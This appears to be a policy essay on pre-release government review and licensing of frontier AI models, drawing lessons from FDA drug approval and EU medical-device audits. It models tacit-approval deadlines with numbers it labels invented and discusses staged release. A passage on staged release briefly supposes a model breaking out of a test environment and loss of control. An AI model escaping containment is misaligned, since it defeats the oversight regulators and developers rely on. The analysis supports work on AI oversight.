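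Finding enough qualified people may be the greater problem. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that no credible independent audit industry exists yet, as Tech Jacks Solutions reported when the bill passed the Illinois House in May. The group has an interest in delaying the rule, but its concern is reasonable. The September accord set an even tighter deadline. Faisal reports that the companies agreed its dates less than four weeks before the end of the year. With so little time, they are likely to hire whoever is available.

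Europe's medical-device rules show the risk of requiring outside reviews before there are enough reviewers. Private organisations called notified bodies check many devices, such as pacemakers and hip implants, before sale. National authorities accredit these bodies, and manufacturers pay them. In 2010 French authorities discovered that the company PIP had filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone, although a German notified body had certified PIP's quality system.

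The EU responded to this and other failures with stricter rules in 2017, and every notified body had to qualify again. When the rules began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified, down from more than 50 under the old system. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and the notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. Lawmakers feared that hospitals would run out of devices, so in 2023 they extended the main deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others.

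AI auditors would have far fewer cases than drug trial reviewers. If ten companies each needed one audit a year, a handful of competent audit firms could do the work. But if each company also needed an outside review for an update every 60 days, the audit firms would have about 60 more reviews a year, all at short notice. A shortage of auditors would then delay releases or tempt auditors to hurry. Governments can avoid much of this problem by accrediting auditors before audits become mandatory and starting with yearly audits. They could also assign auditors to companies and repeat a sample of the tests themselves.

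A government could employ the reviewers itself instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that Britain's civil aviation regulator has more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator around 700. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36. The institute proposes funding a larger AI regulator partly through fees on big developers. But the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that such fees have given drug companies leverage over the FDA. Companies would have less influence over a regulator funded by a compulsory levy they cannot renegotiate than they have over an auditor they hire.

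### Deadlines and tacit approval

A rule like the FDA's 30-day limit would let a developer release a model if the regulator hadn't objected by a deadline. In Europe this would make the law stricter, because the AI Act lets providers release a model without waiting for a regulator's reply. It would loosen the law only in a country that already required approval.

A review deadline helps developers plan, which suits a product that changes quickly. But whether a deadline is wise depends on how much harm an unfinished review might fail to prevent.

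### Illustration: when is silence good enough?

Suppose the deadline has arrived and the reviewers need D more days. Each day of delay costs society C, so waiting costs D × C. Finishing the review prevents harm only if the model has a serious fault, which has probability p, and if the rest of the review would catch that fault, which has probability q. If the harm from the fault would be H, waiting prevents an average harm of q × p × H. Tacit approval is therefore defensible only when

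q × p × H < D × C.

The following numbers are invented. In each case the reviewers need 20 more days, and delay costs €1 million a day, so waiting costs €20 million.

| Case | p | q | H | Average harm prevented by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update | 1% | 30% | €100 million | €0.3 million | Release |
| New frontier model | 2% | 30% | €10 billion | €60 million | Wait |
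| New frontier model, poor tests | 2% | 5% | €10 billion | €10 million | Release, according to the formula |

The model in the last row is just as dangerous as the one above it, but waiting looks pointless because the review is so bad. A government that relied on the formula alone would therefore approve more models as its evaluators became less competent. The sensible response to a low q is to improve the tests, or to limit the release until better ones exist.

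C should measure what society loses from a delay, not what the developer loses. If users can keep working with last month's model or switch to a rival's, a delay that costs the company €1 million may cost society much less. p is also likely to rise at the deadline, because reviewers finish simple cases first and are left with the files that worried them. A developer might also submit a confusing file on purpose to use up the review time. The FDA can guard against this with a clinical hold, and an AI regulator would need a similar power to pause the deadline when answers are missing.

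For harms such as a weapon that kills thousands of people, estimates of p and H are so uncertain that the formula mainly shows what people disagree about. Tacit approval suits reports on changes to a model that has already passed a full review, but a new model with dangerous capabilities should need explicit approval.

### What staged release can do

Drug trials reduce H by using small groups, stepwise dose increases and stopping rules. A developer can imitate this by releasing a model to a few users first. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners at the US government's request. The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days later, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the American think tank Center for American Progress.

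A preview also reduces the benefits of release, so both sides of the inequality change. In the illustration, the new frontier model's review has a 30% chance of catching a fault. Suppose a preview of that model reaches 1% of users but brings 10% of the benefit, because those users are security teams who use it to repair software. The preview is then worth €2 million over 20 days. If harm is proportional to the number of users, H falls from €10 billion to €100 million. Waiting for the review to end would then prevent an average harm of only €0.6 million, so the preview is worth starting earlier.

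But some harm doesn't depend on the number of users. A thief needs only one copy of the model, and a model can break out of a test environment before it has any customers. If €1 billion of the €10 billion is of this kind, H for the preview is still about €1.1 billion and waiting prevents an average harm of €6.5 million, more than three times the benefit. Selecting the first users carefully reduces deliberate misuse but does little to prevent theft or loss of control.

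Small groups also miss rare faults. If 1,000 people each have 20 conversations a day for 12 days, that makes 240,000. Assuming someone would recognise the fault, they have a 91% chance of finding one that appears once in 100,000 conversations, but only a 2% chance if it appears once in 10 million. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rarer fault would still appear about ten times a day. Phase 3 trials have the same limitation, which is why regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale.

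Staging works best if it begins inside the laboratory. A developer could first run the model without internet access, then add a few tools, and later let it work unsupervised for longer, with a stopping rule at each step. This is the closest equivalent to raising a drug's dose slowly, and it covers the period before release, which most reviews ignore. It can't help once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

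Someone must also choose which partners get access first. The Center for American Progress worries that a government could favour its political allies, for example by giving one party early access to the best models before an election. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reduce that risk.

### Should AI models need approval, like drugs?

These reforms would all work with or without a formal licence, so they do not settle the older argument about whether AI needs its own version of the FDA. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a detailed case for one in December 2023. It wanted developers to prove that a general-purpose model was safe before selling it, with compulsory outside audits, because a fault in one model may spread to thousands of products built on it. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urged governments to consider approval seriously and to build the necessary expertise first.

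The AI Now Institute argues that approval gives a regulator so much power because a drug company earns nothing from a drug until it satisfies the FDA, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a cost of business. The FDA finds it much harder to act once a product is on sale. The institute also argues that approval produced much of what we know about drugs, because companies had to do the research to enter the market. This argument applies well to AI, since developers know far more about their models than anyone else does.

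But the same report calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It argues that drug-style review suits particular applications, such as software that reads X-rays, better than the general models they are built on. A reviewer can check whether the software finds tumours, but can't list every harm a general model might cause. For those models, the report suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

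The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell raised related doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found that the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, the harms can spread from one place to another, and many organisations help to build and use a model. They did not permanently rule out approval, because they thought that experience with other AI rules and better tests could remove some of the obstacles.

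Other critics worry more about lost progress. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted in the AI Now report, called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts in its own study that high compliance costs could protect large companies from new competitors. This concern deserves weight, because European trial rules hurt universities and hospitals more than drug companies. It applies less to the few companies that can afford frontier training runs, provided the licence covers only their most capable models.

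The objection about defining the product is harder to answer, as the 60-day illustration shows. Still, a regulator can refuse a model that gives clear help with a biological weapon without foreseeing every harm the model might cause. Limiting approval to a few severe and testable dangers would avoid much of the problem. Such approval would not cover the model's other effects, so companies should not be able to advertise it as proof that the model is safe in general.

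Drug approval also weighs benefits against risks, and AI Now argues that AI policy has neglected the benefits. Without evidence of what a new model adds, a regulator can only guess what would be lost by delaying it, which is C in the illustration. Regulators could reasonably require developers who complain about delay to supply that evidence.

AI Now wrote in July 2024 that compulsory review before release seemed distant. Two years later, the US government was in effect clearing individual models for release. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June gave OpenAI good reason to accept a request to limit its own release, so the Center for American Progress regards the "voluntary" system as de facto licensing.

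Much of the criticism now concerns how Washington makes its decisions. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls the system arbitrary but agrees that government should be able to block unsafe releases. A drug company can read the FDA's rules before it applies and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas AI developers face secret criteria. An article in Just Security argues that the courts would quickly stop any compulsory system that Congress had not authorized by law.

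*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills now in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Both it and the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff use them and before release.

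The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the danger before release, and its government evaluators would avoid the conflict of interest in audits that developers pay for. It would also depend most on the state's ability to hire skilled people. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A developer that updates its model every 60 days would release about nine more versions in that time. But the medical-device rules had problems even with four years between adoption and application, because too few reviewers were ready. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model, which would apply almost immediately, are therefore a sensible way to cover the period while the government recruits and trains its evaluators.
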